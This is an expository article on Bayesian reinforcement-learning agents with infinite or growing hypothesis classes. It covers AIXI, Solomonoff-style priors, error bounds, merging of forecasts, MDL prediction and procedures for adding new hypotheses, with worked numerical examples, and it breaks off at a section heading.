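# Bayesian agents with growing and countably infinite classes of environment hypotheses

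## What is a Bayesian agent, and what is its class of candidate environments?

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker that does not know which environment it is in. It assigns a probability to each environment in a set of candidates, revises those probabilities as observations arrive, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under those probabilities. The agent can be a computer program, a heavily idealised person, or a mathematical object that no computer could run. The method for revising probabilities comes from Bayesian statistics, and the approach to choosing actions comes from reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that learn by trial and error how to collect reward.

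Observations can only shift a Bayesian agent's probability among the environments already in its class, so if the true environment is missing, no amount of data will add it. The easiest case to analyse is a finite class that is fixed before the first observation and contains the true environment. Theorists have relaxed this in two ways, by letting the class be infinite or by letting a finite class grow after the agent has started.

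### Actions, observations and rewards

In the standard model, at each time step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. Actions and observations come from finite sets, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

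The history h is the full record so far:

h = a₁o₁r₁ a₂o₂r₂ … aₜoₜrₜ

A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every possible history:

π(h) = a

An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken:

ν(o, r | h, a)

If these probabilities are all 0 or 1, the environment is deterministic; otherwise it is stochastic. Leike points out that one wrong prediction falsifies a deterministic environment, while an unlikely observation only makes a stochastic one less credible. In general reinforcement learning, what happens next may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago, whereas the more common theory assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant.

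An agent that runs forever may collect an infinite total of reward, and infinite totals are no use for comparing policies. So the theory discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after history h, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

V(π, ν, h) = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + … ]

The expectation is conditional on the agent having seen h and following π from then on in environment ν. With γ = 0.9, a reward 44 steps away counts for less than a hundredth as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99999, the agent has to look about 100,000 steps ahead. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) use this figure in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* to show how quickly planning becomes infeasible. Some writers multiply the sum by 1 − γ to keep values between 0 and 1, which doesn't change how policies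 compare.

### Weights, the mixture and the best policy under it

The hypothesis class is the set of candidate environments ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Before seeing any data, the agent gives each candidate ν a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, and the weights sum to 1. The true environment is written μ. If μ is in the class, it has positive prior weight, a condition theorists call a grain of truth.

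Write ν(h) for the probability that ν gives to all the observations and rewards in h, taking the actions as given. It is the product of the one-step probabilities along the way. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average of its candidates, the mixture ξ:

ξ(h) = w(ν₁)·ν₁(h) + w(ν₂)·ν₂(h) + w(ν₃)·ν₃(h) + …

or, for short, ξ = Σ w ν. After history h, Bayes' rule replaces each prior weight by a posterior weight:

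w(ν | h) = w(ν)·ν(h) / ξ(h)

A candidate gains weight when it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one. Only the environment's responses are evidence about which environment the agent is in, because the agent chose its actions itself.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove in a few lines that the mixture is itself an environment. This is convenient, because any method of planning in a known environment then also works, in principle, for an agent that does not know where it is: it plans in ξ. The value of a policy in ξ is just the average of its values in the candidates, with the posterior weights:

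V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h)·V(π, ν, h)

The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy that maximises this quantity.

Sunehag and Hutter use an argument about betting to justify maximising expected payoff. Suppose that an agent either accepts or rejects every bet, that it accepts a bet exactly when it would reject the other side, that it accepts any combination of bets it finds acceptable, and that it never turns down a sure profit. Then there is a single assignment of probabilities under which it accepts every bet with a positive expected payoff and none with a negative one, so the agent is Bayesian. The argument does not determine which probabilities the agent should start from. Sunehag and Hutter also think the conditions fit only an agent that can plan its whole life in advance, and they loosen them for agents that cannot.

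### Two levers, two candidates

Suppose a machine has two levers, Left and Right, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent considers two candidate environments: ν₁, in which Left is the good lever, and ν₂, in which Right is. It initially assigns ν₁ the higher probability.

| Candidate | Left pays with probability | Right pays with probability | Prior weight | Weight after Left pays nothing |
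|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| ν₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

At the start, Left has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and Right has 0.46. The agent pulls Left and gets nothing. Candidate ν₁ gave this outcome a probability of 0.3 and ν₂ gave it 0.7, so the mixture gave it 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of ν₁ is 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39, and ν₂ has the remaining 0.61. The expected payoff of the next pull is about 0.46 for Left and 0.54 for Right, so the agent switches to Right.

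Looking one pull ahead is enough in this case, whatever γ is, because both levers give equally good information about which candidate is true. It may not be enough on a machine where Left always pays 0.5, while Right always pays 1 in ν₁ and never pays in ν₂. If ν₁ has weight 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the expected payoff of the next pull is 0.5 for Left and 0.2 for Right, so looking one pull ahead favors Left. Pulling Left forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. But a single pull of Right reveals which candidate is true. With probability 0.2, Right pays, and pulling it forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. With probability 0.8, the agent receives nothing on that turn and goes back to Left, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, which is more than 5, so the Bayes-optimal policy tries Right.

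So a Bayes-optimal agent explores, without being separately instructed to, when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. If the weight of ν₁ were below 1/11, the same calculation would favour Left, and the agent would never find out what Right does. An agent told the true environment before it began could expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, while even the best policy under uncertainty gets only 5.6. Leike proves that, in general, the best value achievable in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values in the candidates.

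### Classes with no last member

A set is countably infinite if its members can be arranged in an endless list where each has a finite position. The whole numbers and the fractions are countably infinite, but there are too many real numbers between 0 and 1 to list this way, so a class containing a coin for every possible bias is uncountable.

The most studied countable class is that of all computable environments, those whose probabilities some computer program can calculate. A program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list all programs by length and, within a length, alphabetically. There are no more computable environments than programs, so the class is countable. Equal prior weights are impossible here. Any positive number added infinitely often exceeds 1, and zero added infinitely often is still zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the weights

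w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. Simple environments start with more, no computable environment starts with zero, and the total comes to at most 1, which is close enough to a probability for the theory to work. For technical reasons the class also takes in some rules that a program can only approximate from below.

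The Bayes-optimal policy for this class and these weights is AIXI, the best-known Bayesian agent in this literature, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Leike uses the name AIXI only for the universal class, while Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, apply it to the Bayes-optimal policy over any countable class.

A smaller countable class consists of all finite partially observable Markov decision processes whose probabilities are fractions. Such a model has finitely many hidden states. Each action moves it from one state to another with certain probabilities, and the state it lands in determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The class is countable because, for any number n, only finitely many models have at most n states and denominators no larger than n, so one can list those for n = 1, then the new ones for n = 2, and so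 on. All of these models are computable, so the previous class contains them. The restriction to finitely many states matters because, as Leike observes, a model with infinitely many states can reproduce any environment by using each possible history as a state.

A countable class of environments is probably large enough from a computational point of view. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), whose main argument relies on countability, defends it on this ground. Leike adds that current physical theories are computable and that nothing suggests the universe is uncomputable. Neither point shows that an agent could use such a class.

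### Holding the whole class, or growing a working set

An agent can have access to infinitely many candidates in two ways. A whole-class agent, such as AIXI, gives every candidate positive weight before the first observation and from then on only reweights them. A growing-set agent holds a finite working set at any time and adds members as it goes. Sunehag and Hutter build such agents from two functions. The first takes the history and returns a finite set of environments, and the second takes this set and returns an action.

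The whole-class agent is the neater of the two because it never has to add a hypothesis. It already gives weight to every computable theory, including those nobody has thought of yet. Its behaviour is also settled in advance. Leike notes that reaching a history does not change what the Bayes-optimal policy had planned to do there. A growing-set agent cannot have such a lifelong plan, because its current plan leaves out environments that it will consider later.

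One reason to accept this is computation. With a finite class, the time for each update grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) identifies computation as the main practical difficulty with mixtures, because good general prediction needs a rich class and a rich class is slow to compute with. With an infinite class, a direct calculation never finishes. Veness and colleagues described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", but Leike later proved that even this was too strong. No program can produce guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's actions, although a program can do so for a policy whose value is at most a chosen ε below AIXI's. Incomputability is still the central difficulty in the account of AIXI in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

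The computational argument for a small working set is limited, because some very large classes have enough internal structure for an agent to update all their members together. Veness and colleagues did this with context trees, models that predict from recent history, and used them to build a working agent. A small working set also doesn't reduce the computation needed for planning. With two actions and two possible responses per step, a naive search 20 steps ahead has to examine 4²⁰ futures, about a trillion, even if the agent is certain of its environment.

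The other reason is that people, including scientists, think of theories late. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses: the kitchen takes the required precautions and each dish has a 1% chance of infection, or it does not and the chance is 20%. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion under the first hypothesis and about one in three thousand under the second. If she began with equal weights, Bayes' rule makes her more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Instead, she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, in which case every dish was certain to test positive.

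Bayes' rule has no step for adding a hypothesis. A hypothesis outside the original set has no weight, or in effect a weight of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) explain in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that, for the standard Bayesian, a hypothesis formulated later therefore keeps probability 0 forever. They also argue that a sufficiently large initial set would not solve the problem, because no agent can include every possible truth from the start, even in theory. They trace the alternative to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Abner Shimony, who held that inference works with a limited set of "seriously proposed hypotheses" and that this set expands as people propose more.

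These two reasons lead to different kinds of growing set. Sunehag and Hutter assume that the designer already has the infinite list and that the agent takes the next environment from it whenever it is ready for one. The designer could have assigned every weight on the list in advance, but using a finite set saves effort. Wenmackers and Romeijn, and Sterkenburg and de Heide, consider new hypotheses that nobody had written down before. Such a hypothesis may have been formulated in response to the same data it now has to explain, and it has no weight assigned in advance.

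## What changes in prediction when the prior covers infinitely many environments?

If the agent's actions are fixed in advance, it only has to predict. Each environment is then a rule that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and the mixture ξ is the agent's forecast. The agent can give all candidates equal prior weight only if the class is finite. In an infinite class, some candidates must have small weights, and most of the new features of infinite classes come from these weights.

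### How fast the weights fall

Because the weights sum to 1, at most 100 candidates can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and under any prior all but finitely many candidates fall below any given positive threshold. The agent therefore has to favour some candidates before it has seen any data. The traditional argument for equal weights is the principle of indifference, which says to treat candidates alike when no information favours one over another. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, accepts this for small finite classes but notes that such principles typically break down for countably infinite ones.

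The weights in a prior over infinitely many environments can fall slowly or quickly. Setting w(νᵢ) = 1/(i(i+1)) gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These weights sum to 1 because 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1), so each term cancels part of the next. Setting w(νᵢ) = 2^(−i) gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which fall much faster. The 20th environment has weight 1/420 under the first prior and about one in a million under the second.

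Both priors depend on the order in which the environments are listed. Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory of prediction in 1964, tied the weights to description length instead, which leads to the weights 2^(−K(ν)) that AIXI uses. Hutter derives them from Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that is consistent with the data and Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Up to a constant factor, the resulting mixture is the probability that a universal computer prints the observed sequence when its program is chosen by random coin flips.

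For most positions n on a standard list of computable environments, this weight lies between 1/(n·log² n) and 1/n, again up to constant factors. But a simple environment keeps a substantial weight however far down the list it is. For example, the number 2^1000 has a short description, so the environment at that position has far more weight than 1/2^1000.

After n ones in a row, the universal mixture gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when n is a simple number. An agent that had seen the sun rise every day would therefore give a higher probability to it not rising on day 2^20 than on an ordinary day nearby. Hutter finds this strange but "not completely absurd", since people did expect software failures on 1 January 2000. The probabilities of a zero have a finite sum over all days, so the agent can only rarely give a zero a high probability. A more serious problem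 is that K depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, but Hutter concedes that this constant can make predictions for short sequences arbitrary.

### Why the total error is finite

The prior weight of the true environment μ limits how much error the mixture can make over its whole lifetime. The argument starts from the fact that ξ(x), the probability of an observed sequence x, is a sum of terms that are never negative. One of them is w(μ)·μ(x), so

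ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x)

for every sequence x. This property is called domination. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

ln[ μ(x) / ξ(x) ] ≤ ln[ 1 / w(μ) ]

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its one-step probabilities, so the left side is a sum with one term for each time step. Now average over the sequences that μ generates. Each term becomes an expected relative entropy (also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when the forecast matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. Relative entropy is always at least as large as the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. Therefore

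E[ Σₜ Σₐ ( μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past) )² ] ≤ ln[ 1 / w(μ) ]

where t runs over time steps and a over the possible next observations. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, states this result for any finite set of observations, and Solomonoff had proved it for binary ones in 1978.

The right side stays the same however long the agent runs, so the errors must shrink to zero. The derivation doesn't depend on the number of candidates, and it doesn't require the observations to be independent or the future to resemble the past. The prior affects the bound only through the weight it gives to μ.

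Suppose the truth is the 1000th candidate on the list.

| Prior | Weight of the 1000th candidate | ln(1/w) | log₂(1/w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on exactly 1,000 candidates | 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 1/(i(i+1)) on an infinite list | 1/1,001,000 | 13.8 | 19.9 |
| 2^(−i) on an infinite list | 2^(−1000) | 693 | 1,000 |

If the true environment is the 1,000th candidate, covering infinitely many candidates instead of 1,000 equally weighted ones only doubles the bound under the slowly falling weights 1/(i(i+1)), but makes it about 100 times larger under 2^(−i). For binary observations, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) gives Solomonoff's version of the bound, in which the expected squared errors in the probability of a 0 add up to at most ½·ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. So the expected number of steps at which the forecast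 is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 345 under equal weights, 691 under 1/(i(i+1)) and 34,657 under 2^(−i).

Every candidate has a finite bound of this kind, but no single bound holds for all of them, because the weights approach zero and ln(1/w) grows without limit. A different prior would lower the bound for some candidates and raise it for others. With Solomonoff's weights the bound is K(μ)·ln 2, and Hutter shows that no other prior computable by a short program lowers this bound by more than a constant.

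These bounds hold on average, so an unlucky agent could do worse. Hutter also measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√ξ − √μ)² over the possible next observations. The probability that the total of this distance over the agent's lifetime exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is less than 1% for c = 10. For relative entropy, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves high-probability bounds and a bound that changes with the data. After a history h, the expected remaining error is at most ln(1/w(μ | h)), where w(μ | h) is the posterior weight of the true environment. While this weight is at least one half, the expected remaining error is at most 0.69, however small the prior weight was. Misleading data can lower the posterior weight, which raises the bound.

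Even a predictor that knows μ can't reliably guess a fair coin, so the mixture's mistakes are best compared with that predictor's. Hutter proves that the square root of the mixture's expected number of mistakes exceeds the square root of the informed predictor's by at most √(2·ln(1/w)). If ln(1/w) is 13.8 and the informed predictor has 10,000 expected mistakes, the mixture has at most about 11,080. The excess can be much smaller when the observations are easier to guess. Leike shows that if they are binary and their true probabilities are always at least ε away from one half, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most ln(1/w)/ε. With ε = 0.1 and the same w, that bound is 138 over the agent's lifetime.

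### Counting mistakes when nothing is random

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, explains the general argument using a simpler one for the deterministic case. Each candidate is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, so a single wrong prediction eliminates it. At each step the agent adds up the weights of the surviving candidates that predict 0 and of those that predict 1, then predicts the bit with the larger total.

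When the agent is wrong, the candidates that predicted the wrong symbol held at least half of the surviving weight, and they all drop out. After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) of the original weight is left. The true candidate never drops out, so w(μ) ≤ 2^(−m), which means that

m ≤ log₂[ 1 / w(μ) ]

For the 1000th candidate, the agent makes at most 9 mistakes under equal weights on 1,000 candidates, 19 under 1/(i(i+1)), and 1,000 under 2^(−i).

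An agent could also follow the first surviving candidate on the list and move to the next survivor whenever it fails. That agent makes at most 999 mistakes before it reaches the 1000th candidate, and the majority rule with weights 2^(−i) has no better guarantee. Under these weights, each candidate weighs as much as all later candidates combined, so the later ones can never outweigh the first survivor, and the majority rule follows it except in ties. Under 1/(i(i+1)), the candidates after the i-th together weigh i times as much as the i-th, so they can outweigh it.

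The logarithmic bound is the best possible for some classes. Hutter considers a class of 2ⁿ binary sequences, one for each possible pattern of the first n symbols. For any deterministic predictor, one of these sequences has the opposite of the predicted symbol at each of the first n steps, so the predictor makes n mistakes. The infinite list of all sequences that eventually become all zeros contains such a class for every n, so no predictor can have a single limit on its mistakes for the whole list. Such a limit does exist for some other infinite lists. If candidate k is k zeros followed by ones forever, an agent that predicts 0 until it sees a 1, and 1 from then on, makes a single mistake whichever candidate is true.

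### Forecasts of the whole future

Some hypotheses concern more than the next observation. "All ravens are black" is a claim about every raven anyone will ever observe. Total variation distance compares two forecasts on claims like this. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. The forecasts merge if this distance goes to zero as data accumulate.

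Blackwell and Dubins proved the main theorem about merging in 1962. If every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ, then the forecasts of ξ merge with those of μ, with μ-probability 1. A grain of truth is enough to meet this condition, because ξ(A) ≥ w(μ)·μ(A) holds for every event A as well as for finite sequences. Like the bound on total error, the theorem does not require independent observations or an unchanging environment.

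An agent can predict the next observation well without predicting the whole future well. Suppose each raven is black with an unknown probability θ, and the agent has a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. After n black ravens, its probability that the next one is black is (n+1)/(n+2), which soon approaches 1. But its probability that the next k ravens are all black is (n+1)/(n+k+1), which falls to zero as k grows. So the agent gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero however many black ravens it sees. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* traces this to the prior, which gives θ = 1 no weight. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter moves half of the prior onto θ = 1. The probability that all future ravens are black is then (n+1)/(n+2), or 99.9% after 1,000 black ravens.

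Merging matters for an agent that collects reward, because the value of a policy depends on the whole future. If the agent keeps to one policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. The policy may still be a poor one, since the agent may never learn what other actions would have brought. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) rely on merging in environments that contain other learning agents, whose behaviour keeps changing. They also stress how hard it is to ensure a grain of truth in a rich class of such environments.

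Merging has no guaranteed speed. The error bound for forecasts h steps ahead is h times the one-step bound, and forecasts of the infinite future have no such bound. Hutter gives an example with two candidate sequences, one made up entirely of ones and the other of n ones followed by zeros. If the second is true, the observations cannot distinguish it from the first before step n + 1, and n can be arbitrarily large.

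Hutter's 2009 paper generalises the theorem to cases where its condition fails. Take any rule ν. On almost every sequence that μ generates, either the ratio ν(x)/μ(x) goes to zero or the forecasts of ν merge with those of μ. Hutter applies this to an agent that predicts with one candidate at a time, following the minimum description length principle (MDL). The agent picks the ν with the smallest value of

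−log₂ ν(x) + K(ν)

which is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the help of ν, plus the number needed to describe ν. With a finite class, the agent eventually stops picking candidates whose ratio goes to zero, and all the others merge with the truth. With an infinite class, it might keep moving on to ever more complex candidates. Hutter rules this out by combining all candidates beyond the m-th into one mixture. Their total weight shrinks as m grows, and so does the probability that the agent returns to them infinitely often.

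An agent can merge with the truth without averaging over its candidates, but its error bound is much worse. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove bounds for minimum description length (MDL) prediction that are exponentially larger than the Bayesian mixture's, growing in proportion to 1/w instead of ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. They show that these bounds are sharp even for classes made up only of coins with different biases. If the true environment is the 1000th candidate under the prior 1/(i(i+1)), the MDL bound is about a million times a constant, instead of 13.8.

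### Good predictions without finding the true hypothesis

An agent whose forecasts have merged with the truth may still not know which candidate is true. Suppose ν₁ is a fair coin, and ν₂ is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 on the first toss and is fair after that. The agent starts with equal weights, and the first toss lands heads. The weight of ν₂ rises to 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, and stays there because both candidates assign the same probabilities to all later tosses. The agent's forecasts match the true probabilities from the second toss on, whichever candidate is true.

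Hutter shows that grouping environments that become indistinguishable in the long run, and asking the agent only to find the right group, does not avoid this in general. Two environments may behave identically forever if the first observation is a 1 and differently forever if it is a 0, so whether they belong in the same group depends on that observation.

Leike shows that each posterior weight in a mixture converges, though the weight of the truth need not approach 1. An MDL agent may never settle on one hypothesis. Suppose the truth is a coin with a constant bias, and a rival candidate has a bias that varies from toss to toss but converges to the true one. Hutter notes that if the rival's bias oscillates in a suitable way, the comparison between the two keeps changing sign, so the agent switches between them forever, even as its predictions become as good as if it knew the truth.

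Stronger assumptions make it possible to identify the true environment. If every candidate treats the observations as independent draws from a fixed distribution, the evidence against each false candidate grows in proportion to the number of observations, and MDL eventually selects the true one for good. Hutter reports that this reasoning extends to stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics do not change over time and can be estimated from any single long run, but essentially no further.

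Guessing well requires even less than merging. In one of Leike's examples, a coin lands 1 with probability 1/3, and the agent is certain that the probability is 1/4. Its forecasts never merge with the truth, but it always guesses 0, as it would if it knew the true probability, so it makes no extra mistakes.

### Countable mixtures for uncountable families

A countable list leaves out most of the possible biases of a coin, but a mixture over the list can still predict environments not on it. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, asks when such a mixture can predict every process in a family, however large the family is.

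The first result is that if some predictor merges with every member of a family, then so does a mixture over countably many of its members, with any positive weights that sum to 1. To prove this, Ryabko picks the members one at a time. Relative to the given predictor ρ, each member μ covers a set of sequences that has positive probability under ρ. The first pick covers nearly as much of ρ's probability as any member can, and each later pick adds nearly as much as possible to what is already covered. Because the total probability is only 1, the additions must shrink to zero, so after countably many picks no member covers a set of positive ρ-probability that the picks have missed.

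No predictor merges with every coin in the family of all coins. For each p, the sequences in which the long-run share of heads is exactly p form a set, and the sets for different values of p are disjoint. A predictor that merged with every coin would have to give each of these uncountably many sets positive probability, but only countably many disjoint sets can have positive probability.

A weaker, achievable standard requires only that the expected relative entropy of the next-step forecasts, averaged over time, goes to zero. Ryabko proves that if some predictor meets this standard for every member of a family, some mixture over countably many members does too. *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) emphasises that the guarantee covers even members to which the mixture gives no weight.

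For coins, a mixture over the rational biases is enough. If the true bias is p, then for any rational q the average error after n tosses is at most

ln(1/w(q))/n + [ p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The first term goes to zero as n grows, and the second can be made arbitrarily small because there are rationals arbitrarily close to p. For p = 1/√2 (about 0.707), choosing q = 0.7 makes the second term about 0.00012. A similar mixture over processes with finite memory and rational parameters predicts every stationary process in this average sense. Neither theorem guarantees that a given family has a predictor.

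The choice of prior weights can determine whether the agent learns at all when the candidates only come close to the truth. If the truth is among them, the weights affect only the size of the error bound. In Ryabko's example, each candidate is a sequence of k zeros followed by ones forever, and the true sequence is all zeros. After t zeros, the only candidate not yet ruled out that predicts a 1 next is the one with k = t. Under weights 1/(k(k+1)), it has a share of 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight, so after 1,000 zeros the agent gives a 1 a probability of 1/1,001. Under weights 2^(−k), its share is always one half, so the agent still gives a 1 a probability of one half after 1,000 zeros.

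## What probability should a newly added hypothesis get, and is adding one a form of conditioning?

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so an agent that adds a hypothesis needs another way to decide how much probability to assign it and which old hypotheses to take that probability from.

Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. Clark Glymour raised it in 1980 alongside the problem of old evidence, and John Earman developed both in 1992. The standard example of old evidence is the orbit of Mercury, which shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains it, and physicists counted it as strong support for the new theory. But an agent that has already conditioned on an observation gives it probability 1. Conditioning on it again changes nothing, so by that standard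 Mercury's orbit could not support general relativity.

One response is that physicists in 1915 did learn something new, namely that general relativity implies Mercury's known orbit. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic but point out that this response works only if the theory already has a probability that the discovery can raise. So the agent has to solve the problem of new theories first.

### Adding a hypothesis that already has a prior weight

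The problem has an exact solution if someone has fixed a prior over the whole class in advance and the agent merely works with a finite part of it. Call the working set S. The agent's beliefs are the full prior, conditioned on the history h and on the assumption that the true environment is in S:

w(ν | h, S) = w(ν)·ν(h) / Σ w(κ)·κ(h)

where the sum runs over all members κ of S. To add a newcomer, the agent multiplies the newcomer's prior weight by the probability that the newcomer gives to the past data, includes this product in the sum, and divides by the new total. The result is exactly the full prior conditioned on h and the larger set. The products for the old members stay the same, so the ratios between them do too, and each old member loses the same fraction of its probability.

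Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. The agent's working set contains one hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.5, with prior weight 1/2, and another that it is 0.25, with prior weight 1/4. The agent then adds a third hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, with prior weight 1/8.

| Bias | Prior weight | Probability of the ten tosses | Weight × probability | Belief before the addition | Belief after |
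|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.000977 | 0.000488 | 99.6% | 36.7% |
| 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.0000086 | 0.0000021 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 1/8 | 0.006711 | 0.000839 | none | 63.1% |

The new hypothesis immediately gets a probability of 63%, while the fair coin remains about 228 times as probable as the coin with bias 0.25. The agent would have the same beliefs now if it had considered all three coins from the start. Adding the hypothesis late affects only the predictions the agent made before adding it. The agent must keep a record of the history to calculate how well the new hypothesis would have predicted it.

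An agent that skipped this calculation would give the new hypothesis only its share of the three prior weights, 1/7 or about 14%. The agent would then need about 12 more tosses with the same proportion of heads to raise that probability to 63%.

Adding a hypothesis in this way is conditioning in reverse. Conditioning on an observation rules out possibilities, whereas an agent that enlarges its working set weakens its assumption that the truth is in S. Returning to S later would be ordinary conditioning. The new hypothesis can rise from probability zero because it always had a weight of 1/8 in the full prior, and its probability was zero only under the assumption that the truth was in S.

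The 63% is also conditional on the working set, which leaves out candidates with a total prior weight of 1/8. If these are all coins with fixed biases, none of them can give these tosses a higher probability than the newcomer does, so the newcomer's probability in the whole class is at least 39%. If almost all of the remaining weight instead belongs to a rule that predicted these exact ten results with certainty, the newcomer's probability could be as low as 0.7%.

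### A hypothesis for everything not yet thought of

When nobody has written down the whole class, a new hypothesis has no prior weight to look up. In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed giving the agent one extra hypothesis, the catch-all, which says that none of the stated hypotheses is true. When someone thinks of a new theory, the agent takes it out of the catch-all, leaving a smaller catch-all. Earman called this "shaving off".

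Earman also saw a drawback in giving the catch-all a fixed amount of probability at the start, since later theories have to share what earlier ones have left. For example, if the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets a prior of about 0.0001, however good it is. Shimony had advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability. The catch-all also makes no predictions of its own, so it's unclear what probability it gives to any observation.

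Wenmackers and Romeijn developed Shimony's idea into three procedures. The vocal procedure uses symbols for the unknown quantities. The catch-all has a prior τ somewhere between 0 and 1, and it gives the data an unknown probability x(h). Each explicit hypothesis νᵢ has its usual prior multiplied by 1 − τ, so its posterior probability is

(1 − τ)·w(νᵢ)·νᵢ(h) / [ (1 − τ)·Σ w(ν)·ν(h) + τ·x(h) ]

Nobody can evaluate this, but the unknowns cancel in the ratio of any two explicit hypotheses' posterior probabilities. When a new hypothesis appears, the agent splits the catch-all's prior τ between the new hypothesis and the remaining catch-all, as if the new hypothesis had been there before the data. It then applies Bayes' rule to the old evidence.

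The silent procedure leaves the catch-all out of the calculation and makes every probability conditional on the working set. When a hypothesis is added, the agent chooses its current probability q directly and multiplies the probability of each old hypothesis by 1 − q. This is simpler, but the agent may choose q without using the data already seen.

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid. The agent uses the silent procedure while its set of hypotheses stays the same, switches to the vocal procedure when it adds one, and then returns to the silent procedure. In the restaurant example, the inspector has five positive salmonella tests and is almost certain that the kitchen is careless, until she thinks of contaminated test strips. If she retroactively gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the five tests count against the careless kitchen, which ends up at 0.03%, with contaminated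 strips at 99.97%.

Equal priors give the new hypothesis a high starting probability. If the inspector knew that one in a thousand batches of strips was contaminated, she could use 0.001 as the retroactive prior and divide the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. The posterior probability that the strips are contaminated would then be about 86%. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using such base rates where they exist.

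With the same weights, the hybrid procedure gives the same numbers as conditioning a prior over the whole class. But the agent chooses the new hypothesis's weight after seeing the data, which can greatly affect the resulting probability. In the coin example, suppose that before the agent adds the third bias, someone proposes a device that was certain to produce exactly the ten results that occurred. With a retroactive prior of 1/8, this device would have a probability of 99.6%. But before the tosses there were 1,024 such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence, and no reason to prefer this one. If they share the 1/8 equally, the device that matches the data gets only 20%. The agent should therefore ask what prior it would have given the new hypothesis before the tosses, although this may be hard to judge after seeing them.

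All three procedures have the same limitation, which Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. They specify what the agent should believe on the supposition that the truth is among the hypotheses it is considering, but not how confident it should be in that supposition. Leaving this confidence unspecified also answers Earman's worry about a shrinking reserve, because a catch-all with no definite probability can't run out of it. But an agent that has to choose between actions may need to know how probable the supposition is, since a good action under every explicit hypothesis could be disastrous if none of them is true.

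### The ratio rule

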